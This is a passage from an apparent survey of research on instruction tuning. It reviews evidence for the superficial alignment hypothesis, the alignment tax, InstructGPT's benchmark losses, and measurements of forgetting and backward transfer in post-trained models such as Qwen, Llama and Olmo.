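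This fits the hypothesis well, but the base model was always continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun, so the comparison cannot show what the base model would have written alone. A few changed tokens can also matter a lot. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but finding the other 5% could still be very hard.

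Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed prompt, called URIAL, to replace tuning. It is about 1,000 tokens long and contains a general description of how an assistant should behave and three worked examples in the style of a modern chatbot. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and engagement. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its official tuned version. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its tuned version, but the smaller Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, slightly below its tuned version at 4.47.

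With worked examples in a plain style, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18. The low score supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that the grades depend heavily on style. Lin and colleagues thought tuning might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the results.

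| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned versions of Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, two models Lin and colleagues had used, on first answers. With Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, it fell well behind the tuned versions, especially on follow-up questions. Part of the gap came from the prompt, which contained no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The official tuned models had also been through much more than a small round of instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. When Zhao and colleagues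 used the same few high-quality examples for prompting and for fine-tuning, the two methods scored almost the same on first answers, but fine-tuning was still clearly better on follow-ups.

They also found that much of URIAL's apparent success came from the settings for choosing tokens rather than from the prompt. When the program always took the most probable token and penalized repetition, another version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

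### Following instructions without instruction data

Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions from LIMA's training data and trained two 7-billion-parameter base models on the answers alone. The models could learn from this data what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. They also trained models on single tasks, such as writing a poem from its title. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred each model's answers to those of the same base model tuned on LIMA with the instructions included. A figure of 50% would mean the judge preferred each model's answers equally often.

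| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone worked nearly as well as ordinary instruction tuning, probably because the base models could already match answers to requests. The researchers compared the probability of the right answer to an instruction with that of a good answer to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after it. However, the base model tended not to give either kind of answer much probability.

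More surprisingly, tuning on a single task was enough to produce some instruction following. A model tuned only on poems could give an ordinary factual answer to a factual question. Models tuned on word problems kept small habits, such as ending an unrelated answer with four hash signs and a number, and only the model tuned on chess produced its training task whatever the request. Varied training still produced much better answers, and even the best single-task model lost about 70% of its comparisons with a model tuned on varied examples.

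Hewitt and colleagues even got the base model Llama-2-7B to follow instructions without further training, by combining its probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules make an answer more likely to end as it gets longer, change the scores of 15 particular tokens, and penalize words already used. The judge preferred the resulting answers to the tuned model's 24.4% of the time, about ten times as often as it preferred the base model's answers without the rules. The rules contain no knowledge of the subjects people ask about, so whatever the model got right came from pretraining.

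Similar evidence comes from the large task collections used to support the first view. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), models trained on instructions that gave little beyond the form of the output did almost as well as models trained on full task definitions. Models also did almost as well when the worked examples in their training prompts paired inputs with the wrong outputs, as long as there were no more than 50 training examples per task. Some of the improvement on held-out tasks may therefore come from learning which kinds of answer are acceptable.

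### What accuracy tests show

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024), the main reply to LIMA, used questions with definite answers. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The two tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and multihop questions, which require several facts in sequence, such as naming the office held by the actress who played a certain role. The researchers measured accuracy and also used GPT-4o to choose the better answer.

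| Test | Accuracy after LIMA | Accuracy after task training | GPT-4o preferred LIMA version | GPT-4o preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got far fewer answers right. On the multihop questions it preferred the more accurate model, so style doesn't always mislead a judge. But the mathematics result shows that a high preference rate doesn't prove that a model has learned a task.

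Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the errors of models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the data increased to the full training sets of 7,500 examples for mathematics and 2,700 for multihop questions. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

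This is strong evidence that a few examples are not enough for every task, but weaker evidence that the additional examples created new ability. Accuracy depends on both what a model can work out and how reliably it does so, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned to apply its reasoning better.

Their results on recent news are harder to explain this way. They wrote questions about 100 events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. A version already trained on multihop reasoning answered 32% of the direct questions correctly. After further fine-tuning on the events, it answered 81% correctly, and its score on questions that combined an event with another fact rose from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can add knowledge if the examples contain it. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that ordinary instruction data contains few facts that are new to the model.

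Pretraining still strongly influences the results of tuning. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tuned 90 models and compared their zero-shot results with those of the base models given worked examples. The tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks as the prompted base models, though the tasks in the tuning data also had an effect. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do. But the correlation does not establish such a limit, because a better base model may also learn more from tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues found this with larger models, which gained more from additional examples than smaller ones did.

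### Instruction data in pretraining

All of these comparisons assume that a base model has learned only from ordinary text. That was a fair assumption for GPT-3 but is often false for recent models. Hewitt and colleagues could not be sure whether Llama-2's developers had deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, so they chose as their second model OLMo-7B, whose developers had not.

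*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models include high-quality instruction data before post-training begins. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues put part of FLAN into the midtraining data, along with examples from the fine-tuning set of an earlier model, Tülu 3. They used blank lines instead of the special markers that separate turns in a chat, so the material looked more like ordinary text. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model series pretrained on text mixed with a large collection of instructions and answers covering dialogue, reasoning, mathematics and code. *FineInstructions* goes further and reports training 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on up to 300 billion tokens of instructions and answers made from ordinary documents.

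If a recent "base" model follows instructions after 1,000 examples, or after a short prompt, its earlier training may have already included examples of instruction following. Such a result therefore cannot show that predicting ordinary text was enough to teach the skill.

### Measuring how much information tuning needs

The dispute over LIMA was partly about words, because Zhou and colleagues had not defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" exactly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a quantity that researchers can estimate. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it has access to the weights:

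C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ on T ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper bound. The researchers built three kinds of program, containing a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of added weights. They counted the code and data in each program, but not the model or standard software libraries. This lets them compare prompting and fine-tuning by program length.

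For most of their experiments, they used models from the end of the first pretraining stage, which for Olmo 3 comes before the instruction data in midtraining. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, most of which was the code itself. Without adaptation, none of the three models tested scored above 29.6%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

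To gain the last few points on GSM8K, from 72.2% to 78.4%, the larger Olmo model needed about 151 kilobytes, more than 250 times as much as it needed to reach 72.2%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore answer the 2024 reply by arguing that a short program can reach a high score even if reaching the highest possible score takes far more information. Following instructions also took more information than solving math problems. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K but about 3 megabytes on IFEval, which checks requirements such as writing without commas. Both amounts are tiny compared with the model's 23.7 terabytes of pretraining data.

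The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. The best GSM8K score they could get with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo rose from 1.1% before pretraining to 67.6% after it, but reaching the higher score took a program of hundreds of kilobytes. With post-trained models, programs longer than about one kilobyte brought little improvement. Post-training therefore greatly shortened the program needed for the good performance that pretraining had made possible.

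However, the later stages also raised the best score. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, it rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. Instruction tuning alone cannot be credited with the increase, because the later stages included midtraining as well as fine-tuning, and the post-training data contained material for both GSM8K and IFEval. The gain may also be overstated, since a better program might raise the pretrained model's score. Even so, a gain of 24 points is hard to explain as just a change of format.

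This is the best test of the hypothesis so far, and it supports a narrower claim than the original one. Adapting a pretrained model to a task can take very little information, but a short program can change more than the form of answers. The measure also covers only one task at a time. If a few hundred bytes brought a model to a high score in mathematics but lowered its scores on everything else, its measured complexity for mathematics would be the same as if the other scores had not changed. The prediction that tuning should do little harm to a model's abilities therefore needs separate evidence, and there were signs against it even in the work on URIAL. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, Mistral-7B with their prompt correctly answered that it had, while the tuned version said it had not.

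## The view that instruction tuning takes away abilities the model had

Many researchers expect instruction tuning to damage some of the abilities a model learned in pretraining. If tuning only selected a format, it would leave almost everything the model learned intact. These researchers point out that all of a model's abilities depend on the same weights, that the tuning data gives practice in only some of those abilities, and that nothing in the loss protects the rest. They call a drop in an earlier ability after further training "forgetting", whether the ability is gone or only harder to bring out. Research on forgetting in neural networks goes back to at least 1989.

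### How practice at one task can damage another

Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the tuning examples. Let g be the gradient of that loss, a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Let h be the same list for the loss on some other task, and η the learning rate, which fixes how far each step moves the weights. In the simplest form of training, a small step changes the other task's loss by approximately

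−η (g · h)

where g · h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, and the tuning gradient is (1, 2). One step lowers the tuning loss by about 0.5. If the gradient for summarizing is (2, 1), the same step lowers the summarizing loss by 0.4, even if the tuning data contains no summaries. Researchers call this kind of improvement in an earlier ability "backward transfer". But if the gradient for translation is (1, −1), the step raises the translation loss by 0.1.

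Bilingual text recurs throughout pretraining, so later steps can undo damage to the model's ability to translate. If the tuning data contains no translations, later steps have no training signal to correct that damage, and small losses can add up over thousands of steps. Losses are therefore possible, but it doesn't follow that they are large, or even that they are more common than gains.

### The alignment tax

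Lost abilities matter for safety when they result from making a model behave as people want. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes the concern that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". The paper tested this with a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless behavior. Among models fine-tuned on code, the prompt made the smaller ones significantly worse but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced performance, and the reduction did not depend much on model size. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so an alignment tax can occur without the model forgetting anything.

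Ouyang and colleagues explain that the alignment tax matters because people have a reason to use an unaligned model if the aligned one is worse at the tasks they need. They write that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," and they worry most about this happening with highly capable future systems.

The strength of this incentive depends on who benefits from the alignment. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, so most customers had good reason to switch even if InstructGPT translated less well. The incentive not to switch is stronger when the benefit goes to other people, as when a model refuses to help its user harm someone. Researchers still consider whether lost performance is a reason not to adopt an alignment method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies a method applied during pretraining rather than instruction tuning, reports that average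 benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points and concludes that this drop is too small to rule against using the method.

### What InstructGPT lost at each stage

The first well-known measurements of the tax come from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning stage lowered scores on four public tests:

- SQuAD asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer.
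- DROP asks questions about a passage that require steps such as counting or comparing numbers.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.
- The last test is translation from French to English.

Many accounts therefore attribute the tax to reinforcement learning. But an appendix to the paper also gives scores for a model that had instruction tuning on the labelers' demonstrations but no reinforcement learning. The table shows the largest models' scores, all on scales from 0 to 100.

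| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
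| HellaSwag | Few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Instruction tuning alone lowered seven of the eight scores. On zero-shot DROP, it lowered the score nearly as much as the full procedure did. On SQuAD and translation, the model with reinforcement learning scored much lower than the model with instruction tuning alone, so both stages appear to have contributed. Subtracting one column from the next gives only a rough idea of each stage's effect, because the researchers started reinforcement learning from a different model than the one in the "instruction tuning only" column. Their starting model had made 2 passes through the demonstrations instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in.

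The DROP results also show how much a score can depend on the prompt. Without worked examples, the instruction-tuned model scored far below GPT-3, but with them it scored slightly above it. The length of the answers may explain this. DROP measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer written as a sentence of nine or ten words would get only about half the credit. Worked examples show the model that answers should be short.

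With worked examples, instruction tuning raised accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, from 61% to 70%. It also raised the score on QuAC, which asks a series of questions about a passage, from 45.4 to 48.8. Where scores fell, larger models did not consistently lose less. On zero-shot SQuAD, instruction tuning lowered the score of the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 15 points and that of the largest model by 7, but on zero-shot DROP the smaller model lost 4 points and the largest lost 12.

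### Mixing in pretraining text

To limit these losses, the final InstructGPT models also practiced on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, a version that Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx. Training raises the average of

reward − β × log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + γ × log p(z)

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer and z is a piece of pretraining text. The model being trained assigns probabilities p, and the model that reinforcement learning started from assigns p₀. The middle term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and the last term rewards it for still predicting pretraining text well. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated, which doubled the training time.

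PPO-ptx recovered much of the performance lost during reinforcement learning and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The paper reports that it still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation, although on SQuAD the largest model did worse only when the prompt had no worked examples.

A stronger penalty did not work as well as including pretraining text. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers left out the pretraining text, measured the model's movement from GPT-3 itself, and raised β as high as 2, or 100 times the usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuAD still did not fully recover, and the reward fell significantly. This fits the argument about unpracticed abilities, because the penalty compares the two models only on how they answer customers' prompts. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts and still get worse at other tasks.

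Adding pretraining text did not fully solve the problem. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuAD scores started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below. The added text also seems to have brought back some earlier faults. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the largest model gave true and informative answers 75% of the time after reinforcement learning alone and 69% with pretraining text, compared with 25% for GPT-3. For the smallest model, the figures were 52%, 29% and 19%. Adding the text hardly changed labelers' overall preferences.

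### Tasks that resemble ordinary text

Instruction tuning may hurt a base model most on tasks it can already do by predicting text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks, which fits this idea, but a count of wins does not show that FLAN had forgotten anything.

The translation results of Wei and colleagues show a clearer loss from English into Romanian, where the base model scored 22.9 with five worked examples and FLAN scored 20.5 with nine. The researchers had held the translation cluster out of tuning, so FLAN had no practice in it. But lack of practice does not always lead to a loss, since the score for English into French rose from 31.5 to 33.9 in the same few-shot comparison.

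Wei and colleagues suggest a different possible explanation for the smaller models, whose scores on held-out tasks fell. Learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model may have enough left to apply what it has learned about instructions to new tasks.

Newer models show losses on a task even closer to pretraining. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared base and post-trained versions of models from six families on grammar in 101 languages. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word ending, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Among the largest models in each family, average accuracy fell from 81.9% before post-training to 78.3% after. Google's Gemma 4 lost 9.5 points, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 lost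 1.0.

In the seven languages with the most text on the web, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 94.5%. In the 36 languages with the least, it fell by slightly fewer points, from 65.3% to 62.5%. But guessing would score 50%, so the models lost about 18% of their advantage over guessing in the rarer languages, compared with 7% in the common ones.

These figures cover all of post-training, not just instruction tuning. Chen and Jumelet tested the base models on plain sentences but put the post-trained models' sentences inside a chat template, the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Some of the gap may come from judging an isolated sentence in that unusual setting.

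### CapTrack's wider set of tests

Researchers commonly measure forgetting as a fall in an average score. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard definition. If c₁ to c_K are a model's scores on K general benchmarks, its general capability is

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

and forgetting is C before training minus C after it. A gain on one benchmark can hide an equal loss on another, and the measure misses any ability that the benchmarks do not test.

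Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, give an example of the second problem. After they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on a knowledge test and by 0.7% on an instruction-following test. Its score on multilingual tasks, however, fell by 16.4%. They therefore sorted 28 benchmarks into three groups:

- What a model can do with a good prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning or working in several languages.
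- What it does by default, such as how long its answers are and whether it attempts an unclear request.
- How reliably it carries out instructions, for example by keeping to a required format, using tools or remembering earlier turns of a conversation.

They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass through 60,000 instruction examples, half of them legal or medical and half general. They also trained models with the preference optimization method DPO, both alone and after instruction tuning.

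They report relative changes, so a ten-point fall counts as a 12.5% loss from a starting score of 80 but a 25% loss from a starting score of 40. They acknowledge that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable.

Instruction tuning caused the largest losses in all three groups and both subject areas. In the main comparison, the two methods used different amounts of data and different learning rates, so the researchers ran another in which they matched the number of examples, the mix of subjects, the learning rate and the batch size. Instruction tuning then lowered scores by 12.66% and DPO by 2.71%. (The main text gives 12.66% as the overall figure, while an appendix words it as "up to" about 12.7%.)

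Thede and colleagues think DPO does less damage because its loss includes a fixed copy of the starting model. Let a be the increase in the log probability of the better answer, relative to that copy, and b the same for the worse answer. The loss is

−log σ(β(a − b))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The push from each pair is proportional to σ(−β(a − b)), so it weakens as the model separates the two answers. With the setting used here (β = 0.1), it falls from 0.5 when a and b are equal to 0.12 when they differ by 20. Ordinary instruction tuning keeps pushing until every token in the example has a probability of 1.

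DPO can severely damage some abilities. In eight training runs, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that a version of DPO had no detectable effect on extracting information (−0.55), a small effect on writing structured data (−3.52) and a catastrophic effect on a routing task (−30.16). Extraction survived even though the preference data did not directly cover it, which is evidence against the simplest form of the forgetting argument, in which a model loses any ability that the new training does not cover.

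Which training stage does more harm evidently depends on the method and the data. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning seemed to cause most of the loss. Thede and colleagues also tried another reinforcement learning method, GRPO, on three medium-sized models with legal data and found an average loss of around 4%, similar to DPO's.

### Which abilities CapTrack found to suffer

The next table shows average changes after instruction tuning on legal data, by model family.

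| What the researchers measured | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and basic skills | Stable | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Attempting underspecified tasks | Little affected | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Covering the main points of a reference answer | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

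Most of the losses in knowledge and skills were in mathematics and code. Llama's reasoning score also fell by 8.2%. Models in all three families lost little of their ability to use information from the prompt or avoid unsupported claims.

Qwen models were steadier on most measures but did badly on multilingual tasks. Llama had the worst average loss on those tasks, at 29.4%, while Gemma was largely unaffected. Model size made no consistent difference, except that smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources.

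The loss in instruction following is the strangest result, since instruction tuning is supposed to improve it. When the researchers applied DPO afterwards, Llama's loss shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of the main points rose from 14.1% below the starting level to 4.8% above it. The researchers caution that such recoveries may be superficial, for instance if a model regains coverage by padding its answers.

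Applying DPO directly to the original models also made them less likely to refuse unsafe requests. The refusal score fell by 1.1% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. This differs from an alignment tax, in which training for better behavior reduces a model's abilities, because here training for legal work weakened a safety behavior that the developers had already added.

### How much of this is lost ability

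Many of these changes would not be losses for every user. A lawyer, for example, may prefer an answer that is a third shorter and has no emojis. Thede and colleagues make this point, and note that models whose default behavior changed sharply often kept stable scores when prompted well. The overall 12.66% figure includes such changes, so it does not mean that the models became 12.66% less capable.

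The largest fall in the table is especially hard to interpret. To test how models handle underspecified tasks, the researchers took long prompts that ended with a question and removed the question by cutting the last 100 tokens. A language model then judged whether each response attempted the task or refused. Gemma attempted the task far less often after tuning, but when someone sends a long document with no question, asking what they want may be better than guessing.

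The 29.4% fall on multilingual tasks and the losses in mathematics and code are harder to dismiss, because those benchmarks measure correct answers.

All seven models had already been through their developers' instruction tuning and later stages. CapTrack therefore measures the effect of a further round, which is what a company usually does when it adapts a released model to its own field. Some of the lost behavior, such as a chatbot's formatting habits, probably came from the developers' post-training and not from pretraining. The study gives good evidence that a round of instruction tuning can damage what a model does well, but it cannot show how much a base model loses when it first becomes an assistant. Replacing the legal examples with general instructions did not consistently reduce the damage, so the damage is not specific to legal and medical data. Merging the tuned model with the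 original, or using LoRA to restrict the update, reduced the losses but also reduced the gains in legal work.

Those gains varied widely. Instruction tuning changed scores on a large legal benchmark by −0.7% to +9.6%, depending on the model. On a test of identifying causal claims in medical papers, all seven models improved by 15% to 350% of their starting scores. But when a language model compared answers to patients' questions, it rated the tuned model's answer above the original's in only 9% to 42% of cases.

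## The view that the losses are modest and the gains larger

People who hold this view accept that further training can damage a model, but they argue that the alarming figures come from experiments that don't resemble how developers train. In the usual laboratory set-up, researchers train a model on several tasks in sequence, then test it on the first. Developers usually train on a large mixture of tasks, check the result on many benchmarks and can try again if something important got worse. If these precautions work, the models they release should have lost little.

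In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in nearly 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a released model and the version its training started from. They class the losses in seven of the ten earlier studies they list as high, but they found far less forgetting in widely used released models.

### Counting the questions a model loses and gains

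Gains and losses can cancel out even within a single test. If training makes a model fail 50 questions it used to get right and get right 50 that it used to fail, its average stays the same. Harmon and colleagues count this as a real change because, in their example, knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore put the same questions to both versions of a model and count two things:

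- Forgetting is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong.
- Backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right.

Backward transfer minus forgetting equals the change in accuracy.

Most of the tests are multiple choice, so some changes come from guessing. Suppose each question has k options, and a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. Let a be its accuracy before training and b its accuracy after. For every lucky guess there are k − 1 unlucky ones, so if a share 1 − a of the answers is wrong, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1). A lucky guess looks like forgetting if the model gets the same question wrong after training, and the researchers put the probability of that at 1 − b. The share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is then

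(1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)

The same reasoning, applied in reverse, gives the same figure for backward transfer. The researchers subtract this figure from both counts and set any negative result to zero.

Take a test with four options on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, because the model loses 15% of the questions and gains 5%. The chance term is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.02, or 2%. Corrected forgetting is therefore 13% and corrected backward transfer is 3%, which still differ by 10 points. (The paper has its own example, in which accuracy also falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. It gives the corrected figure as about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

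The correction is rough and can be too small. Suppose a model knows the same 60% of the answers before and after training and guesses afresh at the other 40% each time. If a quarter of its guesses are right, its accuracy is 70% both times. Three-quarters of the questions it guessed correctly before training will be wrong afterwards, which is 7.5% of all questions. The formula subtracts only 3%, leaving 4.5% counted as forgetting even though the model has forgotten nothing. The error arises because the formula uses the model's average chance of being wrong for each lucky guess, but a model is more likely than average to fail a question it doesn't know.

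In practice the error seems to be smaller. Harmon and colleagues think that further training barely changed one of their models, the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2, and it shows 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. They also recalculated some results using only answers that stayed right or wrong across repeated runs, and found the same overall trends.

### What released models lost and gained

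The next table compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of questions lost and the second is the percentage gained.

| Type of question | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 |
| Math, multiple choice | 7.7 / 18.9 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 6.2 / 17.8 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
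| Math, free response | 2.5 / 14.9 | 2.6 / 18.7 | 2.8 / 21.6 | 3.9 / 18.6 |
| Logic | 10.9 / 10.2 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 5.5 / 13.3 | 4.6 / 9.0 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 / 11.4 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.5 / 10.4 | 4.4 / 9.5 |
| Common sense | 7.0 / 10.8 | 5.4 / 17.5 | 3.9 / 8.7 | 3.7 / 7.5 |
| Language | 8.7 / 7.7 | 9.2 / 8.3 | 9.5 / 7.2 | 8.6 / 8.3 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 |
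| Knowledge | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 15.3 / 7.7 |
| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 15.2 / 3.0 |

Overall, gains exceed losses at every model size, but only by about one to three points. The clearest benefit is in math, where the models gained at least twice as many questions as they lost. The overall figures seem to leave out the free-response math problems, since Harmon and colleagues reported the same totals in 2025, before adding those problems. Including them would probably increase the net gain.

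The losses are largest in culture, at 12% to 17%, and in knowledge, where they reach 23%, but both names are broader than the tests behind them. "Culture" has two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending movies. "Knowledge" covers general facts, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories, so the 23% loss does not mean that the 14-billion-parameter model forgot nearly a quarter of the facts it knew. It lost 5.3% on the liberal arts group, which covers history, law, politics and similar subjects.

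Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, lost 10.8% of the questions and gained 11.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from variation between runs. On multiple-choice math questions it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%, but on culture questions it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%.

The pattern does not hold for every released model. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a series that Alibaba had trained further on code before instruction tuning. At all four sizes, these models lost more questions overall than they gained after instruction tuning. The smallest lost 13.0% and gained 7.4%, and the largest lost 8.4% and gained 7.6%. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%. The reasoning model QwQ, trained from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, lost only 5.4% overall and gained 10.3%, and it gained 54.8% of the free-response math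 problems. The general-purpose models in the study gained about as much as they lost, or more.

Whether these losses are modest depends partly on what they are a share of. Harmon and colleagues measure them as a share of all questions, and call a loss below 10% low and one from 10% to 20% moderate. They also estimate how many questions a model answered correctly without guessing, by subtracting lucky guesses from its accuracy. By that estimate, the smallest Qwen2.5 base model answered 50.2% of questions correctly without guessing, so a loss of 8.5% of all questions is about 17% of those correct answers. The equivalent loss for the largest model is about 9%.

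Harmon and colleagues think the gains probably come from tuned models making better use of what they already knew, rather than from new ability. They caution that when a tuned model loses an answer, it may likewise still have the knowledge but no longer produce it. The testing method also favored the tuned models on some questions. On MMLU, a large exam-style test that supplies most of the multiple-choice math, the base models had to answer at once, while the tuned models could reason step by step. This may explain some of the improvement in math.

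### How a prompt can make knowledge look lost

Base models and tuned models perform best with different prompts. Harmon and colleagues gave the tuned models a plain request to think step by step and end with a line such as "Answer: B". They gave the base models worked examples to show the form the answer should take.

They chose this approach after a test of the Coder base models gave misleading results. They had put the questions in a chat format without examples, and the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal compared with ordinary Qwen2.5. This was largely because of the form of the answers. When asked who was president of the United States, a Coder model might answer and then continue with code, so the scoring program could not find the answer. With worked examples in the prompt, the apparent forgetting was much smaller.

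Similar problems arose with other models. Some wrote code that stored the right answer in a variable and printed it. Others gave a number when the test asked for the letter next to it. A grading program that looks only for a letter marks these answers wrong. When the researchers had a language model read the answers instead, the most extreme results became less extreme, but the overall trends stayed the same.

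The form of the answers may also explain InstructGPT's apparent loss on DROP, which disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

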